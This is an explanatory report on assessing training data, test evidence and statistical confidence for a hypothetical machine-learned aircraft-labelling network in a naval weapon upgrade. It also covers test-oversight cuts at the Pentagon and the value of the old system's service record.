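| Best Practices Report | Where does the data come from, and does it match the mission? | A total number of tracks, with no places, dates or equipment faults |
| Measurement Report | Do the quality and quantity of the data meet the requirements? | A high score against a ranking written after the contractor collected the data |
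| Test and Evaluation Readiness Report | Do testers have data that the developers have never seen? | A test set that the developers chose themselves |
| Missing and Sparse Class Tables | How well does the model recognise each class when inputs are absent? | One success rate, with every input working |

The plan covers the first nine of the fourteen level-of-rigour tasks in Nagy's slides. One of the other five is the confusion matrix, a table that counts each kind of right and wrong answer. The matrix matters for the invented ship because a single success rate would not distinguish neutral aircraft labelled hostile from missiles labelled neutral. A contract that orders the plan should also require the matrix.

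The slides also define five levels of confidence according to how many tasks a programme performs. "Minimally confident" requires only the first four tasks, while "highly confident" requires all fourteen, across five stages of development. The levels could help a programme decide how much work to order, but they are a poor measure of confidence in the result, because a contractor could complete every task and discover that the data was bad.

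### Data sources and absent inputs

Nagy sorts training data into three "modalities" according to how it reaches the model. In modality 1, several sources each supply one or more attributes, which are separate pieces of information such as speed or height. In modality 2, a single source supplies all the attributes together, as a camera image does. Modality 3 combines the two.

The hypothetical network uses modality 1 if it receives the radar track and the friend-or-foe reply separately, and modality 2 if another computer first merges them into a single record. The contractor should train the network on the arrangement the ship will use, because faults look different in each. With separate sources, one can fail while another works but has nothing to report. In a merged record or an image, the faulty part may be harder to find and remove.

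Nagy distinguishes missing data from sparse data. Data is missing when the equipment that should supply it fails or gives an impossible value, such as a ship's speed of 1,000 knots. Data is sparse when the equipment works but there is nothing to record. Missing data normally appears as a blank and sparse data as a zero.

The hypothetical network could label an airliner hostile if its training data doesn't distinguish an aircraft's failure to reply from a fault in the ship's friend-or-foe equipment. A failure to reply is a reason for suspicion when the equipment is working, but when it is broken, no aircraft appears to reply. If the contractor recorded both cases as zero, the network could learn to treat silence as hostile, and one equipment failure might then make every neutral aircraft look dangerous. A zero can also be a real value, since an aircraft flying due north has a course of zero.

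In *Increasing Confidence in Machine Learned (ML) Functional Behavior* (Nagy, 2021), the robot project's software removed both kinds of faulty input before they reached the algorithm, so the project did not test whether keeping them separate improves a model's answers. Separate codes also cannot resolve every case. The British Tornado shot down in 2003 had a fault in its own friend-or-foe equipment, so a ship with working equipment would have recorded the aircraft's failure to reply as sparse data. The invented ship's training set needs examples of neutral aircraft that fail to reply.

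Changes to the connections between systems can corrupt good data. Suppose a software update on the invented ship switches height reports from feet to metres, but the network still reads them as feet. It would read the height of an airliner at 30,000 feet as 9,144 feet, less than a third of the real figure. Nagy calls this kind of undocumented change "data drift". Other engineers use the term for changes in the conditions that the data describes, so the contract should define it. The contract should also require success rates both with clean inputs and after testers have deliberately introduced faults.

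### Coverage of each class

Nagy asks whether each class, or label that the model can assign, has enough varied examples to avoid overfitting, in which a model succeeds only on inputs that closely resemble its training examples. He attributes the opposite problem, underfitting, to too little data. A model can also underfit because it is too simple, and more data will not fix that.

One of the class tables is used to check whether the classes have roughly equal numbers of examples. Suppose the contractor offers 60,000 training tracks, half neutral and half hostile. The classes are balanced, but only 3,000 of the neutral tracks are light aircraft and helicopters. If the friend-or-foe equipment was broken for only 20 of those, the network has had little chance to learn to recognize such aircraft when they don't reply to a friend-or-foe signal.

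Counting combinations would reveal this gap. SoS-VO's *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* describes how ideas from combinatorial testing can measure how thorough a data set is. One measure is the share of possible pairs of conditions that appear in the data. Suppose the ship's engineers record two groups of aircraft, three friend-or-foe states and three height bands. Aircraft group and friend-or-foe state can pair in 6 ways, aircraft group and height in 6, and friend-or-foe state and height in 9, which makes 21 pairs in all. A data set with 18 of them covers 86%, and the engineers can see which three pairs to collect next. They would also need to set a minimum number of tracks for each pair, because otherwise a single track would count as coverage.

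Balanced classes can conflict with another of Nagy's requirements, that the proportions in the data match the mission. At sea, neutral aircraft vastly outnumber missiles. The Department of Defense advises that when a system must handle very rare events, representative data will not be sufficient and "may be counterproductive". A network trained on realistic proportions might score well by labelling everything neutral, because so few of its examples would be missiles. The contractor should therefore add examples of rare, dangerous cases to the training data. Testers still need data with realistic proportions to estimate how many errors to expect at sea.

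Nagy also suggests that each hand-written scenario would need 50 or more variations, and that the whole training set would need tens or hundreds of thousands. He does not explain how he arrived at these figures, so a contractor cannot show that the data is adequate just by meeting them.

### Synthetic data

Programmes use simulated data when real examples are scarce, as they are for missile attacks on ships. Nagy's main worry is that a simulation may reproduce the target well but leave out the noise, clutter and gaps in real sensor data. He identifies this omission as a main cause of poor performance after deployment. The Department of Defense adds that a learned model may respond to different features of its input than a physical system would. A simulation good enough for testing a missile's motor may therefore be unsuitable for training a network.

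Suppose nearly all of the invented contractor's hostile tracks come from a simulator, while the neutral ones are real recordings. The simulated tracks are smooth, and the recorded ones jump about and sometimes disappear. The network could learn to label smooth tracks hostile. It would do extremely well on test tracks from the same two sources, but might label a real missile neutral because its track jumped about.

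The engineers could check for this by simulating neutral aircraft too. If the network labelled simulated airliners hostile far more often than recorded ones, the engineers would suspect that it had learned to recognise simulated tracks. Even a few real hostile tracks from exercises or past attacks would provide a second check.

Nagy recommends varying synthetic examples at random to prepare a model for surprises. This helps the model handle unusual combinations of the conditions the simulator includes. But a simulator programmed with twelve types of aircraft will never produce a thirteenth, however many tracks it generates.

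### Independent review and test data

Nagy asks whether outsiders will review the training, validation and test data and compare the function's success rate with those of other AI functions in industry. A useful review involves more than reading the contractor's summary. On the invented ship, a reviewer could label 500 tracks without seeing the contractor's labels. If the two sets of labels disagreed on 25 tracks, at least one label would be wrong for each of those tracks, which make up 5% of the sample. Nobody could then use either set to confirm that the network's error rate was 0.1%.

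Testers also need data that the developers have never used. Nagy proposes selecting it at random before development starts. If live data is scarce, he suggests keeping all of it for testing. GAO cites similar government-wide guidance, under which evaluators should use data that the vendor cannot access and that closely resembles the data in actual use.

The same airliner may fly the same route every day, so a random split would put nearly identical tracks in both the training and the test data. Nagy's test-data advice does not address this problem. The invented ship's programme should instead hold back whole patrols for testing. It should also keep its 20,000 recorded neutral tracks from the contractor, because a network trained on them would score better on them than on new tracks.

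Nagy suggests using a blockchain, a shared record that is difficult to alter, to track everyone who handles the test data. The record could show that a developer had seen the test tracks, but not that a label was wrong. An ordinary access log might be enough if the Navy controls the data.

### The Training Set Alignment Test

The Training Set Alignment Test checks whether the attributes that matter most to the mission also appear most often in the training data. For each class, people who understand the mission rank the attributes by importance, giving the first the highest grade on a chosen scale and the rest consecutively lower grades. Analysts then count how often each attribute occurs in the training data and grade the attributes again by frequency. Comparing the two sets of grades produces a single score.

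The next table applies the grading to the invented ship's hostile class, using a scale with a top grade of 10.

| Attribute | Required grade | Hostile tracks that contain it | Observed grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend-or-foe reply | 10 | 0% | 7 |
| Height | 9 | 95% | 8 |
| Speed | 8 | 99% | 10 |
| Course | 7 | 98% | 9 |

The hostile tracks in this example contain no replies because enemy missiles do not send valid ones, and the network needs to learn from that absence. The reply therefore has the lowest observed grade, although its required grade is the highest. This gap would normally indicate a shortage in the data, but here the contractor could improve the score only by adding unrealistic tracks. Engineers could avoid this problem by counting the status of the reply, such as "none received", which every track has. However, that count would be 100% even if the data contained no cases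 of broken equipment.

Nagy's published example comes from the robot project, which used 17 attributes to distinguish five classes. The class for loading robots onto trucks scored 8.3 out of 10 on the test, which does not mean that the model was right 83% of the time. The required ranking came from the team's plan for its simulations, and the observed ranking came from how often those simulations used each attribute. Nagy concluded that the data matched the priorities expected in deployment. However, since the team both wrote the plan and ran the simulations, the score mainly confirms that the simulator followed the plan.

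Nagy's 2021 paper describes the comparison as a weighted calculation, similar to a filter that finds a known signal in noise. The procedure in the 2022 paper ends with the two lists of grades and leaves out this calculation. A contract that required a minimum score would therefore have to state the formula, or the contractor could choose one that gives high scores. The buyer should also test the formula on a completely reversed ranking, because some formulas would score even that above 50%.

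In 2021, Nagy recommended rejecting anything that scored below 50% and called scores below 25% extremely poor. A year later, he suggested that it might be reasonable to expect a score above 50%, or even 75%. These thresholds are one researcher's suggestions, and Nagy does not link them to any rate of errors in use.

### StAR-n and the class tables

Nagy's second measure, StAR-n, stands for "Source to Attribute Ratios", with *n* for the number of priority groups. It concerns the amount of data for each group of attributes. Primary attributes are those that the model should normally receive, and secondary ones serve as a backup when primary ones are absent. Some systems also have a tertiary group. For each class, analysts calculate two ratios:

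- primary attributes divided by all attributes
- examples with primary attributes divided by all examples

They plot the two ratios as a point on a grid with green, yellow and red zones. The programme should agree on the zones before anyone produces the data. The zone the point falls in determines how much evidence the contractor must provide.

| Zone | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Green | Examples from the relevant attribute groups, success rates and the alignment score |
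| Yellow | The same, plus an explanation of how the model will handle the unexpected with an acceptable success rate |
| Red | The same, plus evidence of how someone or something will supervise the model when the unexpected happens |

In the robot project, two classes fell in the green zone, two in the yellow and one in the red. A red result requires the contractor to explain the supervision but does not lead to automatic rejection, so reviewers would have to check that the supervision works.

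Suppose the invented ship's engineers choose height and the friend-or-foe reply as primary attributes, and speed and course as secondary ones. The first ratio is 2 out of 4, or 0.5. Of the 30,000 neutral tracks, 23,000 contain both primary attributes and 29,500 contain at least one. The second ratio is therefore 0.77 if a track must contain both to count as an example with primary attributes, or 0.98 if one is enough. Nagy's definition doesn't specify which rule to use, and the choice could move the class into a different zone.

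The grouping can also give false reassurance. The invented ship's speed, height and course all come from the same radar, so speed and course would be a poor backup for height if the radar failed. Nagy warns of a related problem when he tells analysts not to count the two corners of a smiling mouth as independent attributes. He also concedes that counting attributes is difficult for images, because someone has to identify and rank them in each one.

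The class tables are more directly useful because they include success rates. The programme fills in one set of four tables with requirements and acceptable tolerances, and the developer fills in a matching set with actual results. The four tables cover the number of attributes in each priority group, how often each group appears in the data, success rates with different combinations of groups, and the balance between classes. Nagy's examples use letters instead of numbers, so each programme has to set its own limits.

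For the invented ship, the success-rate table might include these rows:

| Inputs available (invented figures) | Highest acceptable share of neutral tracks labelled hostile | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Friend-or-foe equipment broken | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Height absent | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The engineers chose 0.3% because the old rules had that error rate without using the friend-or-foe reply. When the equipment breaks, the network makes five times as many errors as the old rules (middle row). The ship could then switch back to the old rules, provided the crew or a monitor noticed the fault.

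### Whether the measures predict performance

Nagy is open about measuring a model's training input "instead of the output performance". Measuring both is useful because the network could pass its test and still fail at sea if the training data and the test data both lack helicopters that give no friend-or-foe reply. Checking the data could reveal the gap before the contractor paid for training.

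However, an attribute's frequency does not show whether a model learned to use it correctly. Data with thousands of nearly identical tracks or wrong labels could still get a high alignment score. The robot project shows that analysts can calculate the measures, but Nagy concluded that it "proved" that a programme can assess the quality and quantity of training data. To find out whether the scores matter, researchers would have to train the same model on data sets with different scores and compare its errors on separate, real data, and Nagy reports no such experiment.

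The robot project also shows how quickly the possible cases multiply. Nagy counted 9,580 combinations of present and absent attributes, although the five class totals in his table add up to 9,435. The team ran 15,000 simulations, an average of fewer than two per combination, and each attribute could also take different values. This supports Nagy's argument that developers must set priorities, but it also means that most cases are thinly covered even when the score is high.

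Training for absent inputs can also create a security problem. Nagy gives the example of a phone that fails to recognise its owner wearing a headband. Training the phone to accept more variation makes it more convenient but may make it easier to fool. Similarly, if the invented network learned to accept silent aircraft as neutral, an enemy could switch off its transponder and imitate an airliner's flight path. Nagy wants developers to analyse this trade-off formally.

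Later work has extended the method without validating it. In *Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems*, a Navy briefing to which Nagy contributed, Lange, Coronado and colleagues (2024) combined the level-of-rigour tasks with AMLAS, a method for building a structured safety argument about machine learning. This would help commanders ask whether a new environment resembles the training data, and whether weak development work undermines the argument for using the model there. Lange and colleagues present no test results and acknowledge that testing machine learning "is not settled science". As of December 2026, NOSSA does not appear to have published a standard based on Nagy's measures. Programme staff can use the measures to find gaps and question a contractor, but a good score should not replace a test of the finished network.

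### Contract demands for the invented upgrade

Some bidders will resist sharing their data or charge more for it. The Department of Defense suggests inviting bids with different levels of access, so that a programme can weigh the price of the data against the cost of the extra testing it would need without it. The invented ship's programme could ask bidders to price these demands:

1. Deliver all training and validation tracks with their labels, and record where each came from, who labelled it and which equipment was working.
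2. Let the Navy use the data and the network for testing and retraining throughout the ship's life, and share them with reviewers and other contractors.
3. Agree all rankings, formulas and pass marks with the Navy before collecting data.
4. Count the tracks for each combination of aircraft group, friend-or-foe state and height band, and list the combinations with too few.
5. Use different codes for broken equipment, no reply and a genuine zero.
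6. Report both kinds of labelling error separately, for each aircraft group and with each input removed in turn.
7. Identify every synthetic track, and supply simulated neutral aircraft as well as simulated missiles.
8. Accept a blind check of the labels by a reviewer whom the Navy chooses.
9. Submit the network for testing on the 20,000 recorded tracks, which the Navy will keep to itself, and on hostile tracks that the developers have not seen.
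10. Report any change to the data or its connections, and include licences, retraining and retesting in the original price.

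## How much confidence a test result supports

When a system passes every trial in a test, testers can calculate an upper limit on how often it fails. About 300 trials without a failure support the claim that it fails less than once in 100 trials. Supporting a claim of less than once in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials, and less than once in a million takes about three million. These figures hold only if the trials resemble what the system will meet in use, which is hard to arrange for a weapon.

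### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the invented ship's network labels a fraction *p* of neutral tracks hostile. Its chance of getting one neutral track right is 1 − *p*, and its chance of getting *n* independent neutral tracks all right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, that chance is 37% for 100 tracks but less than 5% for 299. Testers who see no errors in 299 neutral tracks can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%.

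For any confidence level *C*, testers need enough trials to bring (1 − *p*)^*n* down to 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives the number, which they round up:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

At 95% confidence, the top of this fraction is almost exactly −3, and for small rates the bottom is close to −*p*, so *n* is about 3 divided by *p*. Raising the confidence level adds fewer trials than lowering the limit on the rate. For a limit of 0.1%, moving from 95% to 99% confidence raises the number of trials from 2,995 to 4,603, while a limit ten times lower requires about ten times as many trials.

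*MIL-STD-882E* sorts the probability of a mishap into levels, and its appendix gives example figures for each. The table shows how many failure-free trials would support each level at 95% confidence and how the standard rates the risk if the mishap is catastrophic.

| Level | Probability | Failure-free trials | Risk if catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 10% or more | None | High |
| Probable | 1% to under 10% | 29 | High |
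| Occasional | 0.1% to under 1% | 299 | High |
| Remote | One in a million to under 0.1% | 2,995 | Serious |
| Improbable | Under one in a million | About 3 million | Medium |

About 3,000 trials without a failure could move the authority to accept a catastrophic hazard from the service's acquisition chief down to the program executive officer. Moving it down again, to the program manager, would take about 3 million.

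Programmes can misuse the table by choosing a unit that makes a mishap look less likely. The standard's levels describe how likely a mishap is over the life of an item, while a test of the network counts errors per track. On the invented ship, the old rules and their operators wrongly engage 0.03% of neutral tracks, which looks "remote". But over 20,000 tracks, the chance of at least one wrong engagement is above 99%, which is "frequent". To keep that chance below 0.1%, the rate per track would have to be under one in 20 million, and showing this would take about 60 million failure-free trials of the network and its operators together.

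### What one failure does

A single error raises the limit by more than half. These figures are for a test of 3,000 neutral tracks.

| Errors | Measured rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |

To support a 0.1% limit on the error rate despite one error, testers need 4,742 tracks, and they have to choose that number before they start. If they plan for 2,995 tracks, see an error and then continue to 4,742, the network gets two chances to pass. A network with a true error rate of 0.1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

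Zero-failure tests also reject good systems. A network with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 tracks without an error. A longer test that allows some errors can reject good systems less often. The Navy could use all 20,000 of its recorded neutral tracks and accept up to 12 errors, which supports the same limit of 0.1%. The same network would then pass about 79% of the time.

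If the network made 20 errors on the 20,000 tracks in the longer test, its measured error rate would be exactly 0.1%, but the upper limit would be about 0.15%. A contract that caps the error rate at 0.1% should therefore state whether the cap applies to the measured rate or the upper limit.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats every trial as independent. The ship's radar may update one airliner's position hundreds of times, but those updates amount to one trial, because the network is likely to get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong. Repeated flights cause the same problem. If 3,000 tracks came from 150 scheduled flights, each recorded 20 times, the test might be worth little more than 150 trials, and 150 perfect trials support a limit no lower than 2%. A military exercise can have the same problem if the same few aircraft play all the targets.

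Testers also have to score each trial correctly, which requires knowing what each aircraft really was. Suppose their scoring program detects only 80% of wrong labels. A perfect score on 3,000 tracks would then support a limit of 0.125% instead of 0.1%. The limit could be off by much more if the testers took their correct answers from the old rules, because the old rules' mistakes about helicopters would count as correct when the network repeated them. Some aircraft in wartime recordings may never have been positively identified.

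Every trial has to test the same version of the system. Suppose the network mislabels the 2,500th track, the contractor retrains it, and it then labels the last 500 correctly. Only those 500 tracks tested the network that will go to sea, and they support a limit of 0.6%. Counting the earlier 2,499 as well would be unsafe, even if the original fault is gone. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why this is so even for ordinary software. A repair can introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how much worse the new fault might be. The only way the paper sees to regain confidence is to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. This warning applies even more strongly to a network, since retraining can change its answer on any track.

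Finally, the test cases have to match the operational profile, the mix of situations the system meets in use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. In 1993 engineers could not use tests in one environment to predict a program's reliability in another.

This last assumption is the hardest for a weapon to meet. Peacetime recordings contain many airliners and almost no attacks. If the ship's engineers had 40 real missile tracks and the network recognised all of them, the upper limit on the share of missiles it misses would still be 7%. Conditions can also change suddenly. Berzins notes that standard risk analysis treats the probability of an unwanted event as constant over time, although hostile action is much more likely in war than in peace. The Navy-sponsored team found no form of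 risk analysis that allowed for this.

An enemy can also choose the network's inputs. Suppose one flight path in 10,000 makes the network label a missile neutral. A random test of 3,000 missile tracks would miss this flaw about 74% of the time. An enemy who discovered the path could use it for every missile, and the failure rate in the next attack would be close to 100%. Attackers can also craft inputs, called adversarial examples, that reliably make a network give a wrong answer. Berzins reported in 2021 that no published defence against them was viable, although the team had developed one that performed better than earlier methods. The zero-failure formula cannot provide a limit on the failure rate under such attacks, because it assumes that cases occur at random.

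### How an average hides a weak group

Suppose the Navy runs the invented network on 3,000 new neutral tracks from patrols the contractor has never seen, and the network labels none of them hostile. The overall result looks good, but only a tenth of the tracks belong to the group the old rules handled worst.

| Neutral tracks (invented) | Number | Errors | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
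| Light aircraft and helicopters | 300 | 0 | 0.99% |
| All others | 2,700 | 0 | 0.11% |
| Total | 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% |

The test supports an upper limit on the error rate of 0.1% for the average track, but only about 1% for a light aircraft or helicopter. A network that mislabelled one in 200 light aircraft and helicopters would still have a 22% chance of labelling all 300 in the test correctly. If it made no other errors, its average error rate would be 0.05%, well within the requirement.

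Disaggregation, or reporting results separately for each group, reveals this weakness. It also lets the Navy work out how the average error rate would change with the traffic. Suppose the ship moves to a coast where half of the neutral aircraft are light aircraft and helicopters. If both groups' error rates were at their limits, the average rate there would be 0.55%, more than five times the limit from the original test, even though the network and its test result were unchanged.

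The testers need 2,995 tracks of light aircraft and helicopters to bring the limit for that group down to 0.1%. If they recorded traffic as it came, they would have to collect about 30,000 tracks to get that many. They could instead search the Navy's archives for more tracks of light aircraft and helicopters, then weight each group's result by its share of real traffic when they calculate the average.

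The number of tracks needed rises quickly as testers add groups. The contract demands in the previous section divide tracks by two aircraft groups, three friend-or-foe states and three height bands, which makes 18 combinations. Supporting a limit of 1% for each combination takes 299 perfect tracks, or 5,382 in all. But each of the 18 limits has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could reach 60%. To keep that chance to 5%, testers need 586 perfect tracks per combination, or 10,548 in all. Few programmes could test every combination this thoroughly, so testers should use most of the sample for those that the hazard analysis links to a mishap.

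### Why testing cannot prove very low failure rates

Some safety requirements are far stricter than 0.1%. The best-known one, for civil airliners, is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, calculates how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure of a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait is about 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Stopping at the first failure keeps the test as short as possible, but it leaves a large risk of accepting a bad system or rejecting a good one.

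Engineers who repair each fault they find and project the improvement forward may still need an impractical amount of testing time. Butler and Finelli made such a projection from an earlier experiment, in which the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.08% as programmers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

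Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total test time was 22 times the system's estimated average time between failures. After 130, it was 70 times. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the system less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

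They also give a simple way to interpret a test without failures. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failing is 50%. By the same reasoning, the invented network, after 3,000 perfect tracks, has an even chance of getting the next 3,000 right and about a 9% chance of getting the next 30,000 right. Other evidence, such as the contractor's record, could justify more optimism, but it helps less than a contractor might hope. If a contractor's last five upgrades all met their requirements and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the sixth a 6 in 7 chance, or 86%, of meeting its own.

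The limits are less severe for systems that receive few inputs and can process test cases quickly. Butler and Finelli's figure of 1.14 million years is for software that handles ten inputs a second. For software that handled one input a month and took a tenth of a second per test, the same calculation would give 16 days. They excluded such systems because their subject was real-time control. The invented network is closer to the slow case. If it labels a recorded track in a tenth of a second, it could process three million tracks in three and a half days. Collecting the recordings would take much longer, since a ship that records 100 new neutral tracks a day would need 82 years to reach three million.

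Revisiting the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to readers treating their argument as a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The lowest failure rate that a test can support depends on the system, the confidence required and the money available. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, from Britain's defence laboratory, argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. Where it is possible, engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that testing can put a limit on the rate of unsafe failures, though not one low enough for critical avionics.

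For the invented ship, testing can easily support a limit of 0.1% per neutral track, but not a limit of one in a million over the ship's life. A programme that needs the stricter claim has to find other evidence or ask the responsible official to accept a higher risk. Littlewood and Strigini prefer openly accepting a higher risk to claiming more than the technical evidence supports. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, also warned a workshop that expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents are "so often wrong".

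### Simulation

Fast computers make it easy to run millions of simulated trials. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that this had eased the shortage of test time, but that other doubts then mattered more, including whether the test equipment and scoring method could be trusted.

Suppose the invented network labels three million simulated neutral tracks without an error. Its error rate in the simulator is then below one in a million, at 95% confidence. But if 1% of real tracks contain a kind of radar clutter that the simulator leaves out, the network could mislabel all of them, so its overall error rate at sea could be as high as 1%. If the network then labelled 300 real tracks with that clutter correctly, the limit for cluttered tracks would fall to about 1%, and the overall limit to about one in 10,000. That is still a hundred times higher than the limit from the simulator.

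This suggests that testers can use the simulator for the conditions it reproduces well and save scarce recordings for the rest. They would also need evidence for the 1% figure, and that figure would not include a clutter type that nobody had noticed.

### Deliberate stress tests

In a stress test, testers deliberately pick difficult cases, such as a helicopter flying low towards the ship while the friend-or-foe equipment is broken. They find faults much sooner this way than with random traffic, but the failure rate in the test is not the rate to expect at sea. If the network mislabels five of 200 hard cases, the 2.5% failure rate depends as much on which cases the testers chose as on the network. Littlewood and Strigini regard stress testing of software as an aid to debugging rather than a way to measure dependability.

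Testers can get a usable error rate from a stress test if they know how often the difficult condition occurs. Suppose the friend-or-foe equipment is broken for 2% of the ship's time at sea, and the network mislabels 1.5% of neutral tracks during that time. Those errors would add 0.03 percentage points to the average error rate. An enemy who jammed the equipment would make the condition much more common, so testers should report the 1.5% as well as the average.

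Flight tests of learned controllers show how small the samples can be. Even if all 27 of the X-62A's AI-flown intercepts in 2026 had gone perfectly, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 10.5%. The intercepts took place on only eight flights, so they were probably not independent trials. The 14 test points that the aircraft's newer run-time monitor passed would give an upper limit of 19% if they had been random trials. But the testers chose them deliberately, so they are better evidence that the monitor can handle the problems its engineers foresaw than of how often it would fail.

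### Coverage measures

Coverage measures record which conditions a test has tried. Engineers can count paired conditions to find gaps in test data just as effectively as in training data. On the invented ship, this count could show that the test set has no high-altitude helicopters with broken friend-or-foe equipment. Another kind of coverage measure counts how many of a network's internal units the test inputs activate.

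A test can score high on either measure even when the network makes many errors, because the network can encounter a condition, or activate a unit, and still give the wrong label. Coverage is most useful before a test, when engineers can still add missing cases, and afterwards, to check the claim that the test matched real operations.

### Formal verification

A formal proof can cover every input in a defined range, while random testing only samples that range. For example, the ship's engineers could take recorded data from one airliner and try to prove that no error of up to 100 feet in its reported height would change its label to hostile.

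The engineers cannot prove that the network never labels a helicopter hostile, because nobody can write a formula that picks out every radar track made by a helicopter. They can prove narrower properties for tracks close to particular examples, but these proofs don't cover aircraft whose tracks differ from all the examples. Kroll and Berzins think that bounds on a learned system's behaviour can support strong claims of safety within those bounds, but they caution that such claims rest on assumptions that are hard to validate and may change.

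Littlewood and Strigini raise a similar objection to proofs about any software. A proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. If the radar sends heights in metres but the description assumes feet, the proof about a 100-foot error is correct for the description but doesn't apply to the real system.

Hand-written safeguards are often better suited to formal proof than the network. For example, an interlock that blocks engagement of any aircraft sending a valid friend-or-foe reply has a short, exact specification. Engineers could try to prove that its code always enforces the block, whatever label the network produces. The proof would not cover a neutral aircraft whose friend-or-foe equipment had failed, as the British Tornado's had in 2003.

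### Who checks the tests

The people who build an upgrade have reasons to want it to pass, so someone else should check the number of trials, the scoring, the version of the software and the choice of test cases. In the United States, the Pentagon's operational test office does some of this checking, and by law it has to approve the operational test plans of major programmes. The table gives the office's authorised civilian posts before and after the May 2025 cuts, as listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

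| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Sum of the rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The rows for May 2025 appear to leave out some posts, because Breaking Defense gives GAO's total before the cuts as 126 posts, 106 of them filled. On either count, the office had regained some posts by January 2026 but was still much smaller than before the cuts. The number of programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight.

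GAO found that a stoppage on a support contract disrupted the remaining staff's access to test data for about two months, and that they had less secure space for classified work. The office also lost expertise in electronic warfare. On the invented ship, an expert in that field might ask whether the radar recorded any of the 3,000 test tracks under jamming.

The Pentagon expected the reorganisation to save more than $300 million a year, and GAO acknowledged that the change had streamlined some processes. Staff at the office told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the faster "middle tier" buying route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. GAO did not report how many tests, if any, had been avoided. In August, two Democratic members of Congress complained in a letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), that the department had still not produced an analysis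 to justify the cuts.

Testing also had problems before GAO examined the cuts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) compared the department's test policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital models that stay linked to the product, and asking users for feedback throughout. The policies for the two buying routes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked these practices. Early involvement is particularly important for a learned function, because testers have to set aside their test recordings before the contractor starts training. Better policy would not guarantee that testers do this in time, and GAO studied policies and plans rather than whether tests had missed faults.

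GAO made 13 recommendations. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, the Navy rejected the recommendation that test plans include agreements for continuing feedback from users. On the invented ship, those users would include the operators who have to catch the network's wrong labels. As of the August 2026 letter, the department had not addressed any of the 13. In a November 2025 memorandum, the Secretary of Defense had directed the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements. GAO had already sent its draft to the department and did not assess the memorandum's effects.

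Outsiders now have more trouble examining the office's findings. On 30 July 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon said it did this to strengthen operational security, according to POGO, a government watchdog group. POGO found that the files were still online in mid-August and published its own copies. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that members of Congress were demanding an explanation. US law requires an unclassified version of each annual report, but that version may not include the trial counts and test conditions needed to calculate a limit.

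## What the old system's service record is worth after the upgrade

The old system's service record is still good evidence about the parts of the weapon that the upgrade does not change. It cannot show how often the new network will mislabel an aircraft, but the programme can use it as a benchmark to check whether the network does at least as well as the rules it replaces.

### Sorting the record by component

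IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions of use. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) argues that this is too strict. The old system's past operation is not a sample of the changed system's behaviour, but small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. The old evidence therefore keeps some relevance, though it is hard to work out how much.

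A programme can start by dividing the record among the weapon's parts. In *Bayesian Reliability Assessment of Legacy Safety-Critical Systems*, Popov also breaks an upgraded system into partial views, because assessors find it very hard to specify how the failure probabilities of many components depend on each other. For the invented ship, the division might look like this.

| Part of the invented ship | Evidence from service | Value after the upgrade |
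|---|---|---|
| Missile motor and launcher | Firings without a fault | Unchanged |
| Radar | Hours between faults | Mostly unchanged |
| Hand-written alarm for fast closing tracks | Tests and real alarms | Unchanged, if the network cannot slow it down |
| Labelling function | 60 errors on 20,000 neutral tracks | A benchmark only |
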